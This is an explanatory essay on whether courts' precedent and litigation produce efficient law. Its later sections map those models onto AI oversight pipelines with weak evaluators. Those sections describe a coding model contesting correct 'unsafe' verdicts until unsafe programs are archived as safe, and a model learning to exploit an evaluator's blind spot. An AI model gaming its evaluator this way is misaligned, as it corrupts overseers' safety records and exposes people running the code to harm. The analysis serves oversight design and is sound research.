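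Judges with only small biases can also vote very differently. In Katz and Sandroni's model, even the slightest bias decides every hard case, and most of the cases judges see are hard. Two judges could therefore disagree about most of the cases they hear, even if they would agree about nearly every dispute in the country.

Depoorter and Rubin describe experiments in which federal magistrate judges made many of the cognitive errors that psychologists find in other people, though the judges did somewhat better than lay people on some tests. One of these errors is anchoring, in which a number pulls later estimates toward it. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski reported in 2005 that a demand made at an earlier settlement conference influenced the damages judges thought they should award.

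Whether anchoring counts as noise or bias depends on who supplies the number. If plaintiffs and defendants are equally able to suggest one, the errors may roughly cancel, but if only plaintiffs name a sum, the errors favour plaintiffs.

The same experiments found hindsight bias, which is more likely to push decisions in one direction. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. A judge with this bias will sometimes find a careful injurer careless, making negligence work more like strict liability than its wording suggests. In the two-rule model, this would change what the rule does without any judge overruling it. Appeals courts can correct some of these errors, but their judges also know about the accident and so may share the bias.

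## What judges must know for the law to converge

A judge who always sides with plaintiffs is right about every activity for which strict liability is the better rule. We can't infer anything from this about what the judge knows, because the judge would have ruled the same way if strict liability had been the worse rule. A ruling is informative if its probability depends on which rule is better.

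Suppose one judge chooses strict liability in 80 per cent of cases, whether or not it is the better rule, so the rulings don't help show which rule is better. A second judge chooses it in 60 per cent of cases where it is better and 40 per cent where it is worse. A third, who leans heavily toward plaintiffs, chooses it in 90 per cent of cases where it is better and 70 per cent where it is worse. The second and third judges' rulings are both informative, and if each rule is better for half of all activities, both judges have an average accuracy of 0.6. The rulings of a judge who was usually wrong about both rules would also be informative, since anyone who knew this could choose the opposite rule.

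### A proof by swapping labels

If neither the lawsuits people bring nor the rulings judges make depend on which rule is better, litigation cannot favour the better rule. Suppose two worlds differ in one fact, which makes strict liability the better rule in the first and no liability the better rule in the second. Both worlds start with the same law in every jurisdiction.

By assumption, every litigation rate and every overturning probability is the same in both worlds. Strict liability therefore ends up with the same share, s, in each. The better rule's share is s in the first world and 1 − s in the second, and

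s + (1 − s) = 1

The average is one half, whatever s is. For example, if the process gives the better rule 80 per cent of the time in one world, it gives it 20 per cent of the time in the other. With n possible rules, the same argument gives an average of 1/n. The strength of precedent and the number of cases the courts hear make no difference, as long as these too are the same in both worlds.

Judges with a fixed bias towards one rule can still do well by luck. If strict liability happened to be better for 70 per cent of activities, judges who always chose it would be right 70 per cent of the time. But somebody would need information to know that strict liability was the right rule to favour.

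The proof doesn't apply to selective litigation, because the lawsuits depend on which rule is better. In the coin-toss example, people litigate the worse rule at a rate of 0.3, whichever rule that is, so swapping the labels also swaps the litigation rates. The same is true when the better rule is absorbing because nobody litigates it. Cooter and Kornhauser's judges contribute no information about which rule is better, so that information comes from the litigants. They don't have to know which rule has the lower total cost, only what a rule costs them, provided that worse rules cost litigants more.

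A court could learn more from those lawsuits than it would by deciding them with coin tosses. Suppose it kept one rule for twenty periods and counted the challenges. It should expect about six challenges if the rule is the worse one and about two if it is the better one. A court that replaced the rule only if it counted four or more would choose the better rule about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for coin tosses in the long run. But it would have to know the usual litigation rates, and once people realized the court was counting, they would have a reason to file more lawsuits.

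### Overwriting and pooling

Informative rulings are not enough for the law to converge if each one replaces the last. Suppose people litigate both rules equally often and judges have an accuracy of 0.6. The chance that a jurisdiction has the better rule is 60 per cent after its first ruling and still 60 per cent after its hundredth, because the rule in force depends only on the most recent decision.

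Now suppose the court records the rulings and adopts whichever rule most of them favour. If the judges err independently, the majority of 101 rulings is right about 98 per cent of the time.

| Rulings so far | Chance that the latest ruling is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 9 | 60% | 73% |
| 25 | 60% | 85% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% |

The judges are equally good in both columns, but overwriting discards what the earlier judges knew. Overruling in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model has the same defect.

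Strong precedent does not pool judges' information. When a judge follows a precedent he dislikes, the earlier ruling stays in force and his own view of the dispute is lost. To pool information, a court has to treat earlier rulings as evidence and add the new judge's opinion to them.

Pooling past rulings makes the law slow to adapt when conditions change. If each ruling has a 0.6 chance of favouring the better rule, that rule will be about twenty rulings ahead after 101 rulings. If it then becomes the worse rule, it would take about another hundred rulings to cancel its lead. A court that counted only the most recent 25 rulings would adapt much faster, but it would be right only 85 per cent of the time under stable conditions, and the law would never converge.

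### Condorcet's jury theorem

The figures in the table illustrate a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability, p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero.

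Adding two voters can change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. If each voter has probability p of being right, these changes correct a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as they overturn a right one. When p is 0.6, there are three corrections for every two new mistakes, so extra voters help. When p is one half, corrections and mistakes are equally common, so adding voters makes the majority no more reliable than a single voter.

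According to Rubin's survey, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager applied Condorcet's jury theorem to courts in 1986 and showed that adding judges to a panel makes its decisions more accurate. Under the theorem, if nine judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right 73 per cent of the time.

The independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose that on half of all questions every judge relies on the same textbook, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that on the other half each judge forms an independent opinion, also right 60 per cent of the time. The majority of 101 judges is then right about 79 per cent of the time, and adding more judges could never raise this above 80 per cent. In the experiments that Depoorter and Rubin describe, many judges showed the same psychological biases, which is a reason to expect shared errors.

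When judges share a bias, pooling can make the law worse for the people whom the bias harms. Take the judges who choose strict liability 80 per cent of the time whatever the facts. If each ruling overwrites the last, and people litigate both rules equally often, then at any given time 20 per cent of jurisdictions have no liability, including for activities where no liability is the better rule. If courts pool 101 rulings instead, almost every jurisdiction adopts strict liability for everything, and the occasional correct ruling for no liability has no effect.

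If 101 judges each choose strict liability 90 per cent of the time when it is better and 70 per cent of the time when it is worse, a majority will choose it for every activity. The majority will then be right only half the time, less often than one of these judges deciding alone. But the number of votes still helps show which rule is better, because about 91 judges will favour strict liability when it is better and about 71 when it is worse. Someone who knew this could require at least 82 votes before adopting strict liability, and would choose correctly about 99 per cent of the time. To set that requirement, however, they would need some activities for which they already knew the right answer.

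Judges also read one another's rulings, which can stop the law from pooling their private views early on. Suppose each judge's private view is right 60 per cent of the time, and each wants to get the answer right but sees only how earlier judges ruled, not what they privately thought. If the first two judges agree, a third who privately disagrees should follow them, because two opinions outweigh one. Every later judge should do the same. Economists call this an information cascade. If judges follow their own view whenever it exactly balances the earlier rulings, the cascade settles on the better rule about 69 per cent of the time, however many cases follow. Written opinions help if judges explain what they would have decided without the precedent, because later judges can then count each judge's own view separately.

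### A court that adjusts a standard

If each judge slightly adjusts the legal standard the last judge left, the standard accumulates what the judges have learned, so a court can use earlier rulings without keeping a tally of them.

Cooter, Kornhauser and Lane (1979), in *Liability Rules, Limited Information, and the Role of Precedent*, argue that courts can make accident law efficient even when judges lack the information to find the efficient level of care. Earlier studies had concluded that they could not. In their model, the care that litigants take affects what the court can observe but does not directly influence the legal standard, and the court uses what it observes to revise the standard through precedent. They represent the sequence of decisions with differential equations and show that it has one stable resting point, which is efficient.

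A small example, not theirs, shows how this kind of adjustment can work without anyone knowing the efficient level. Suppose a railroad that spends z on spark guards for each trip causes expected fire damage of 100/z. The total cost is z + 100/z, which is lowest when z is 10. The court knows only what railroads now spend and whether spending a little more would save more than it cost.

If the standard is 5, spending one unit more would cut expected damage from 20 to about 16.7, so the court raises the standard. If it is 20, spending one unit less would add only about 0.3 to the damage, so the court lowers it. As a differential equation, this is

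dz/dt = k(100/z² − 1)

where k is the speed of adjustment. The right-hand side is positive below 10, negative above 10 and zero at 10, so the standard moves toward 10 from either side.

A court should separate the information in people's behavior from its own influence on that behavior. If it simply adopted the level of care it saw, it would be copying people's response to its previous standard. For example, if the standard were 5 and everyone obeyed it, the court would find that ordinary railroads spend 5 and leave the standard there.

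The court in the example can also make many mistakes and still keep the standard near 10. Suppose it moves the standard by one unit at a time and chooses the right direction only 60 per cent of the time. In the long run, the standard is within two units of 10 about 63 per cent of the time, and within that range the total cost is at most 2.5 per cent above the minimum. Smaller steps would keep the standard closer to 10, but it would take longer to get there. These judges are no more accurate than the earlier ones, who overwrote one another's decisions and so left the better rule at 60 per cent.

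But the law moves toward efficiency only if judges seek it, according to Rubin's summary of the 1979 model. In the railroad example, judges who cared only about preventing fires would keep raising the standard long after the extra spending stopped being worthwhile.

### What courts don't see

The railroad court could tell whether a little more care was worth its cost. Hadfield objected in 1992 that real courts may not get the evidence they need, because existing rules affect which disputes reach them. As Barzel quotes her, courts can learn only from litigants who chose activities "clearly within the ambit of an existing legal rule".

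Suppose a hundred firms are considering a new chemical process that would earn each of them 10. Sixty of them would cause expected harm of 4 each, and the other forty would cause 20 each. Under strict liability, firms have to pay for the harm they cause, so the forty don't use the process. The other sixty use it and produce a net benefit of 360.

Strict liability keeps the dangerous firms out of the cases a court sees, so a court that looks at its own cases sees only the sixty safe firms. The process appears to earn 10 for every 4 of harm, and a judge might reasonably conclude that strict liability is an unnecessary burden. If the court then removes liability, all hundred firms use the process, earning 1,000 and causing 1,040 of harm.

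Hearing more cases under strict liability would not correct this error, because those cases would all involve safe firms. The court also might not discover its mistake afterwards. Under no liability, victims have little hope of winning, so few sue and the court hears little about the additional harm.

Settlement and publication distort the sample further. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, points out that the disputes people litigate or appeal are not generally representative of all disputes. A judge who learns about an activity from published opinions therefore sees only some of the litigated disputes, which are themselves only some of the disputes that arise.

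A court can still learn from a biased sample if it knows how the bias arose. A judge who understood that strict liability deters dangerous firms could ask why the forty had stayed away. But the answer would have to come from outside the court's past cases, such as from expert evidence or a jurisdiction with a different rule. Barzel accepts that the sample is biased but does not consider this a defect, because he relies on the parties' choices, rather than the judges, to improve the law.

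### When learning costs too much

Even judges who see a fair sample and want efficient law may decide to stop learning. In *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (2010), Baker and Mezzetti study a court whose judges share a goal but have limited time.

In their model, activities range from 0 to 1, for example from very careful to very reckless driving. Activities below some threshold are worth permitting and those above it are not, but the court does not know where the threshold is. Each period, a case arrives at random. The judge can investigate it, at a cost C, and learn for certain which side of the threshold it is on. Or he can decide it by comparing it with earlier cases, which costs nothing but leads to a loss L if he gets it wrong.

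Suppose the court has investigated two activities, permitting one at 0.2 and forbidding the other at 0.8. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, a new case at 0.26 has a 10 per cent chance of being above it. If L is $5,000, permitting the new activity without investigation carries an expected loss of $500, which is less than the cost of investigating if C is $1,000. A judge who considered only the present case would rely on precedent at or below 0.32 and at or above 0.68, and would investigate anything in between.

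A judge who thinks about the future will investigate more, because each opinion helps later judges. Baker and Mezzetti find that the result depends on whether C is more than half of L. If it is not, the court keeps learning until it has found the threshold. If it is, the court stops for good once the uncertain range is no wider than

Δ = 4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL)

where δ is the weight the court gives to the next period relative to the present one. One half appears in the condition because a case in the middle of the uncertain range has an even chance of being on either side. Investigating it prevents an expected loss of L/2.

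Let L be $1,000, C be $600 and δ be 0.9. The court then stops learning once the uncertain range covers less than about 9 per cent of all activities. It draws a line through the middle of the range and, on average, decides up to about 2 per cent of cases wrongly from then on. If δ were 0.5, it would stop when the range was still 80 per cent. (The formula is theirs, but the dollar figures and the results are new.)

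The law in this model therefore settles without becoming fully correct. Baker and Mezzetti argue that correcting it further would be inefficient, because the investigations would cost more than the errors. Total social cost should include the cost of running courts, so perfectly accurate law can be worse than slightly inaccurate law.

The contract doctrine of impossibility excuses people from promises that have become impossible to keep. One economic justification is that the other side is sometimes better able to bear the risk, yet courts also excuse large companies whose shareholders could easily bear it. Baker and Mezzetti offer this as a possible example of a doctrine that isn't worth the courts' time to refine, since people can allocate such risks in their contracts. This is plausible, but one could explain almost any imperfect doctrine this way unless somebody measured what the errors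 and the investigations cost.

The court may also treat identical cases differently while it is learning. Suppose that, with the same two precedents, it investigates only cases between 0.4 and 0.6, and so forbids an activity at 0.62 without investigation. It then investigates an activity at 0.58 and finds that it should be permitted. The threshold must now be between 0.58 and 0.8, so 0.62 is much closer to a permitted activity than to a forbidden one, and the court may permit it without investigation. Such reversals result from learning, unlike those of coin-toss judges. In the published version, Baker and Mezzetti (2012) add that such reversals become less likely as the court learns more.

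In this model, a judge who investigates fully never reaches the wrong answer. Baker and Mezzetti say in a footnote that allowing mistakes would not change the main long-run results as long as decisions were informative on average, because errors would cancel out. Condorcet's theorem has much the same condition. However, if the threshold is 0.5 and a judge mistakenly permits an activity at 0.6, a court that treats the ruling as settled will look for the threshold above 0.6 forever. Later cases can correct the mistake only if the court is willing to investigate below 0.6 again.

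### When the cases stop coming

Baker and Mezzetti assume that cases keep arriving at random, whatever the law is. Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, drops this assumption. In his model, the court regulates a series of firms that cause a nuisance, such as pollution, but does not know how harmful the nuisance is. In earlier rulings, it has classified some levels of output as reasonable and others as unreasonable, and it may have left a range in between unclassified. The court learns only when a firm chooses an output in that range and a case results.

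Suppose courts have held that output up to 40 is reasonable and that output of 80 or more is not. A firm can produce up to 50 and earns an extra 10 for each unit above 40. It pays 300 if it loses in court, and it thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. Each extra unit therefore adds 7.5 to its expected payment, which is less than the 10 it earns, so the firm produces 50 and the court gets a case.

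If the court finds 50 unreasonable, the limit must be between 40 and 50. Each unit above 40 now adds 30 to the expected payment, so no firm produces more than 40, and no further case arises. If the true limit is 48, the law has settled on an inefficient result and will stay there. (The numbers are a simplified illustration, not Parameswaran's.)

Parameswaran finds that the law settles in this way because people no longer have a reason to make legally controversial choices. Some uncertainty remains, and the outcome may be inefficient. A court that wants to investigate 45 cannot do so, because judges have to wait for someone to bring a case. The court could anticipate this and rule more broadly, for example by declaring everything up to 45 reasonable. But a broad ruling can be wrong about activities the court has not examined, and its errors then become law. Narrow rulings avoid this risk,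 but they leave firms uncertain and may discourage useful activity.

Litigants may also deliberately prevent the court from learning. In *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025), clearer law usually benefits defendants, so plaintiffs settle or abandon claims even if going to court would cost them nothing. Defendants sometimes create test cases to get the law clarified. In the pollution example, a firm would gain from learning that the limit was 48, because it could then safely produce 48.

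Parameswaran and Samuel predict that settlement is most likely when the plaintiff is a regulator that cares about the long run, because such a plaintiff has the most to lose from a clear ruling. This is a difficulty for Rubin's theory, in which a lasting interest in the law leads people to challenge bad rules, because the same interest may lead a party to keep a question away from the courts.

### Judges who know the better rule

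Judges can know which ruling is better and still not adopt it consistently. *Why Stare Decisis?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2013) gives the example of patents. Patent protection benefits society by encouraging research. But by the time a case reaches court, the inventor has already done the research, so the best result for that dispute alone is to let competitors copy the invention, even though regularly ruling this way would discourage future inventors.

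They call a ruling that protects incentives "tough" and one that serves only the present dispute "weak". In their numerical example, a tough ruling is worth 15 and a weak one 5 before a dispute arises. Afterward, the tough ruling is still worth 15, but the weak one is worth 20. Without precedent, each court can affect only the case before it, so every court chooses the weak ruling.

Precedent gives courts a reason to resist. The state of the law is a number, τ, the probability that precedent will force a court to be tough. When a court is free to choose and is tough anyway, τ rises to its square root, which binds more future courts. When it is weak, τ stays the same. A tough ruling is worth considering only if

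(1 − δ) × 5 < δ × (√τ − τ) × 10

where δ is again the weight on the next period relative to the present one. The left side is what the court gives up in the present case, and the right side is what it gains by binding later courts. With δ at 0.8, √τ − τ has to be more than 0.125.

The example starts with τ at about 0.32. One tough ruling raises it to 0.56 and a second to 0.75. A third would raise it to only 0.87, an increase of less than 0.125, so no court with a free choice is ever tough again. Precedent then forces the efficient ruling in three quarters of cases, and the remaining quarter permanently get the weak one. Courts stop improving the law because precedent already constrains most of their successors, while the temptation in the present case has not weakened.

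Progress is slow even before that point, because each court prefers to be weak and leave the tough ruling to a later court. In equilibrium, courts that are free to choose are tough only 18 per cent of the time at first, and 10 per cent of the time after the first tough ruling. At those rates, reaching the final state takes about 32 periods on average.

Anderlini and colleagues compare their model with the history of the economic loss rule, which concerns purely financial losses and which Niblett and colleagues traced through American state courts. They report that some states seemed to converge on the rule for about twenty years after 1970, and that courts began to allow more exceptions in the early 1990s. They regard such exceptions as weak rulings, and say their model also produces more weak rulings over time.

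This is true only of courts that precedent does not bind. In the numerical example, the share of these unbound courts that rule weakly rises from 82 per cent to 90 and then to 100. But precedent also binds more courts over time, so weak rulings fall from 56 per cent of all cases to 40 and then to 25. The model therefore fits the later history of the economic loss rule only if unbound courts made most of the decisions in the data. Anderlini and colleagues also assume that everyone goes to court even when they can predict the result, an assumption they acknowledge is unappealing. If people settled the predictable cases instead, most of the cases that precedent decides would disappear from the record, and a growing share of the remaining rulings could be weak even while the law as a whole improved.

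## AI oversight that reuses a weak evaluator's verdicts

The two-rule model applies to any collection of rulings in which new rulings replace old ones and somebody chooses which ones to reopen. Some AI developers now keep such collections because people cannot check everything their systems produce.

### A pipeline and its real counterparts

A company might train an AI model to write programs and have a smaller AI model read each one and decide whether it is safe to run. The smaller model is a weak evaluator, meaning a human or AI judge less capable than the system whose work it assesses. The company stores each verdict with the program. If the coding model objects to a verdict or a human auditor doubts it, the evaluator judges the program again, and the new verdict replaces the old one.

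The company trains a reward model, another AI model, on the verdicts in this archive so that it can predict the verdict on any new program. The company then uses those predictions as scores when it trains the coding model further. When the evaluator judges a new program, the company also shows it similar past cases from the archive, much as a lawyer shows precedents to a judge. A wrong verdict in the archive can therefore affect both what the coding model learns and how the evaluator rules later.

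Several real systems have some of these parts. Databricks' *MemAlign* adapts AI judges to the standards of a company's own experts. The experts review the judge's verdicts and explain what it got wrong. MemAlign turns their explanations into general guidelines, such as a rule to assess the safety of a request by its intent as well as its wording, and keeps the cases the judge got wrong as examples. For each new case, it gives the judge every guideline and the most similar past cases (five by default, according to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*). Databricks compares this to a human judge's rulebook and case history. Users can also remove whatever the judge learned from feedback that turned out to be wrong, which is the system's closest equivalent to overruling.

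Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used MemAlign on nine AI judges of machine-learning code at Databricks, some of which had differed from the experts by up to 0.68 points on a three-point scale. Since MemAlign reuses the experts' corrections, the corrections it stores should be about as good as the experts, at least on the cases they look at. But MemAlign applies a guideline to every later case and uses an example only for similar ones, so an expert's careless generalization does more damage than a careless verdict.

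In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent works through a series of tasks, such as finding a product on a shopping website. After each attempt, an AI judge decides whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system archives lessons from the successes and failures, and the agent looks up the relevant ones in later tasks. The judge was right 72.7 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks. The system simply adds new lessons to the old ones, and nobody contests the judge's verdicts.

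*CyberJurors* (2026) is closer to a common-law court. It covers disputes between online buyers and sellers, each voted on by 17 human jurors. An AI model writes guidelines based on the votes in each case. For a new case, it retrieves the most relevant earlier guidelines and refines them using the new votes.

Archives like these are still unusual. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges that can use tools and plan their own checks, reports that few keep their findings for later cases.

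### From courts to archives

Other writers have compared AI with courts. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed guiding AI systems with a collection of decided cases that reflect a community's values, and *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposed retrieving past cases to guide new judgments by people or machines. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares the two more generally, arguing that training data constrain an AI model as precedent constrains a judge. The term-by-term analogy below is new, and its only support is that the same equation describes both processes.

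| Court model | Oversight pipeline |
|---|---|
| The rule in force in one jurisdiction | The verdict stored for one answer |
| Better rule (G) and worse rule (B) | Correct verdict and incorrect verdict |
| Litigation rates (a_G and a_B) | Challenge rates of correct and incorrect verdicts |
| Judge accuracy (q) | Chance that the evaluator is right when it judges again |
| Precedent strength (β) | Chance that the evaluator keeps a stored verdict it disagrees with |

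With these substitutions, the share of correct verdicts in the archive settles at

s_G = a_B q / (a_B q + a_G (1 − q))

In the court examples, people litigated the worse rule three times as often as the better one, which raised the better rule's share. In the oversight pipeline, the model being assessed has the most reason to challenge verdicts, and it may target correct ones.

### When the model contests its bad marks

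Take a thousand unsafe programs, for which the correct verdict is "unsafe". That verdict lowers the coding model's score, so the model contests 30 per cent of such verdicts in each round. It has no reason to contest a mistaken "safe", and only the auditors reopen those, at a rate of 10 per cent. If the evaluator is right 60 per cent of the time,

s_G = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.18

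or 33 per cent. The evaluator produced every verdict in the archive, yet the archive is right little more than half as often as the evaluator.

The evaluator begins the first round with 600 correct verdicts and 400 mistakes. The model contests 180 of the correct verdicts, and the evaluator wrongly reverses 72 of them. The auditors reopen 40 of the mistakes, and the evaluator corrects 24. That leaves 552 correct verdicts after the first round and about 370 after ten rounds.

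The evaluator would need to be 75 per cent accurate just to keep half of these verdicts correct. If instead the auditors reopened verdicts at random and the model could not contest any, the archive would be 60 per cent accurate, the same as the evaluator. Rechecking would not raise that figure, because each new verdict is no more reliable than the average first one.

The coding model only has to contest the verdicts that go against it, as litigants do. It doesn't have to plan to deceive anyone or identify which of its programs are unsafe. For safe programs, contesting these verdicts helps, because they are the mistaken ones. At the same rates, the archive ends up with correct verdicts on about 82 per cent of the safe programs.

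Overall accuracy can therefore hide the problem. If 90 per cent of the programs are safe, the archive is right 77 per cent of the time, well above the evaluator's own 60 per cent. But it still lists two thirds of the unsafe programs as safe, even though the company set up the evaluator to find unsafe ones.

The result may be worse if the evaluator changes its verdicts when challenged. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that AI judges rarely changed a verdict when asked the same question again, but often did when someone argued with them. Suppose an evaluator reverses half of all challenged verdicts, whether or not they were right. The two overturning probabilities are then equal and cancel, as they do for judges who toss a coin, and the share of correct verdicts on unsafe programs falls to 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 per cent. This would happen even if 95 per cent of the evaluator's first verdicts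 were right.

A company could keep all the verdicts on a program and follow the majority, instead of letting the latest verdict replace the rest. If the evaluator's errors are independent and the auditors keep reopening "safe" verdicts, the majority eventually becomes correct for nearly every program. Without the auditors, the model could contest the verdicts on an unsafe program until "safe" was ahead and then stop. If the evaluator is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that "safe" ever gets ahead is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. That is still better than overwriting, which without auditors would eventually record every unsafe program as safe.

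### What training adds

Training a reward model on the archive can remove the evaluator's errors or make them much worse. Suppose all thousand unsafe programs have the same flaw, a failure to check user input. Without challenges, the archive would have 600 verdicts of "unsafe" and 400 of "safe". A reward model that learned the more common verdict for programs with this flaw would be right about every one, although the evaluator was right only 60 per cent of the time. After the model's challenges, the archive has 333 verdicts of "unsafe" and 667 of "safe", and the same training produces a reward model that is wrong about every program.

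A reward model trained on an evaluator's archived verdicts can learn the truth if the evaluator is slightly above the 75 per cent threshold, but learns the opposite if the evaluator is slightly below it.

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird set out the standard theory of learning from random errors. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) describes their model as one in which each label independently has the same chance η of being wrong, where η is below one half. With enough examples, the errors average out, because the correct label is the more common one for every kind of example.

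The number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the share of labels that are wrong, according to the definition in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). This factor is 5 when 40 per cent of labels are wrong and 50 when 49 per cent are. A majority vote of about 100 labels on identical examples is right 98 per cent of the time when 40 per cent of labels are wrong, as with the pooled rulings earlier. Reaching the same accuracy when 49 per cent are wrong takes more than 10,000 labels.

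The error rate can also vary between kinds of example, since some programs may be harder to judge, as long as it stays below one half for each kind. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this. For example, two evaluators could both be right 80 per cent of the time but make different mistakes. The first misjudges a random fifth of all programs. The second misjudges every program with long, confident comments, which make up a fifth of the total, and judges the rest correctly. With enough data, a reward model trained on the first evaluator's verdicts approaches perfect accuracy, while one trained on the second's stays at 80 per cent. In the second case, the coding model learns that long, confident comments get unsafe programs approved.

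Caputo reports an argument that AI reviewers apply a principle more consistently than a crowd of human reviewers, who get tired and read the same words differently. Consistency makes a system easier to predict, but it can also harm training. Errors from tiredness tend to average out across many reviewers. If one AI reviewer misreads a principle the same way every time, the reward model learns the misreading.

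Deliberate errors are even harder to remove. In learning theory, malicious noise means that an adversary has a fixed chance of controlling each example and can then change both the example and its label. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that the share of corrupted examples limits the learner's accuracy, no matter how many examples or how much computing time it has. Unlike this adversary, a model that contests verdicts can choose its targets, but it can change only the verdicts, not the examples, and only by persuading the evaluator.

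Some uses of the archive do not fail at one half. Reward models usually produce scores, and training often depends only on which of two answers scores higher. In the example, the archive lists 82 per cent of safe programs as safe and 67 per cent of unsafe ones. A reward model whose scores matched these frequencies would still rank a safe program above an unsafe one. The ranking would fail if the model contesting verdicts did so especially often for one flaw. If it contested 80 per cent of the correct verdicts on that flaw, the archive would list 84 per cent of the affected programs as safe, and they would score higher than safe programs.

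Some systems store reasons along with verdicts, which can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. In *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an AI model receives a past case with its correct label and writes out the reasoning that leads to that label. An evaluator later consults this reasoning in similar cases. The labels come from careful human annotation. If they came from a weak evaluator, the model would presumably write plausible reasons for the wrong labels too.

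### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Developers can test an AI evaluator on questions with known answers. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* lists several collections of such questions, including JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. Nobody has a comparable list of legal disputes for which the efficient rule is known, so estimates of q for a human court are mostly guesswork. However, the survey warns that evaluators with high scores on these collections may not be more useful in training. The tests also can't cover questions whose answers people can't establish, which is where a weak evaluator is most needed.

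An AI evaluator can also be copied, which no court can do with its judges. A copy that sees exactly the same material will usually repeat the first verdict, so sending a challenge to it changes very little. This gives some protection against a model that contests everything, but it also means that the copy won't correct honest mistakes. (The protection disappears once the model adds arguments of its own, because the copy is then looking at something new.)

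Using different AI models solves only part of this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 4.8. Condorcet's theorem promises far more than this because it assumes independent errors.

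Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Another difference is that the model pays nothing real to bring a challenge. In the court models, the cost of a trial keeps many disputes out of court. A company could imitate this with a penalty. Say the coding model gains one point when a challenge succeeds and loses f points when it fails, and suppose it can tell which of its programs are unsafe. A challenge to a correct verdict succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so it is worthwhile only if

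0.4 > 0.6f

which requires f to be below 0.67. A challenge to a mistaken verdict succeeds 60 per cent of the time and is worthwhile for any f below 1.5. A penalty of one point would therefore stop the harmful challenges and keep the useful ones. If the auditors then reopened all verdicts on unsafe programs at one rate, the archive would recover from 33 per cent to 60.

The penalty works only if the evaluator is right more than half the time. At an accuracy of one half, both limits are 1, so no penalty can separate the two kinds of challenge. The penalty also depends on training that makes the coding model respond to points in this way.

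Finally, replacing "efficient" with "correct" removes the reason to expect challenges to improve the archive. Priest thought people would litigate worse rules more often because those rules caused them larger losses. When an evaluator wrongly approves an unsafe program, the loss falls on whoever runs the program, who may never have heard of the archive. Priest's argument would apply only if the people who bear the losses could reopen verdicts too.

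Some verdicts are correct only in the sense that experts would agree with them, unlike a verdict on whether a program is safe. In one of Databricks' examples, a customer has been charged twice, and an AI judge approves a reply that the company's experts reject as accurate but too cold. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even people find it hard to apply written principles consistently to new situations, so the experts may not agree with one another.

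### What to measure

A designer would need to know the quantities in the formula for s_G, which don't include an evaluator's overall accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A designer could use a similar set to study challenges.

Suppose the developers add 400 programs to the archive that they already know to be unsafe. The evaluator gives the correct verdict on 240 and the wrong one on 160. In the next round, 72 of the correct verdicts and 16 of the wrong ones are up for review, so the challenge rates are 0.3 and 0.1. The accuracy needed to keep half the verdicts on unsafe programs correct is

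a_G / (a_G + a_B) = 0.3 / 0.4

or 75 per cent. The developers should calculate these rates separately for safe and unsafe programs, because the same behaviour by the coding model has opposite effects on the two groups.

They then need the evaluator's accuracy on the contested programs, measured after it has heard the model's arguments. An evaluator might be right 90 per cent of the time on its first reading but only 60 per cent after hearing a challenge. Someone who put 90 per cent into the formula would expect three quarters of the verdicts on unsafe programs to be correct, but only one third would be.

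How the evaluator receives a challenge may affect this accuracy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests whether AI models accept an argument more readily when a user raises it as a rebuttal than when they see both positions side by side. Developers could run the same comparison on their known programs and use whichever format produced fewer mistakes.

The model doesn't challenge most of the mistakes in its favour, so the sample of wrong verdicts under review is small. If the evaluator corrects 10 of the 16 wrong verdicts under review, its true rate of correction could be anywhere from about 35 to 85 per cent. The developers could get a better estimate by sending more of the known mistakes back to the evaluator as a separate test, without counting them as challenges.

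The correlation of errors matters most when a second evaluator hears the challenges. Suppose two evaluators each misjudge 20 per cent of the known programs. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same program in 4 per cent of cases. If the developers find that this happens in 12 per cent of cases, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The second evaluator would then correct only 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes, although it judges 80 per cent of all programs correctly.

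## Experiments and audits with noisy, random and weak evaluators

The pipeline example used invented figures, but researchers have trained real AI models with evaluators that make mistakes, and in one case with only a coin toss as the evaluator.

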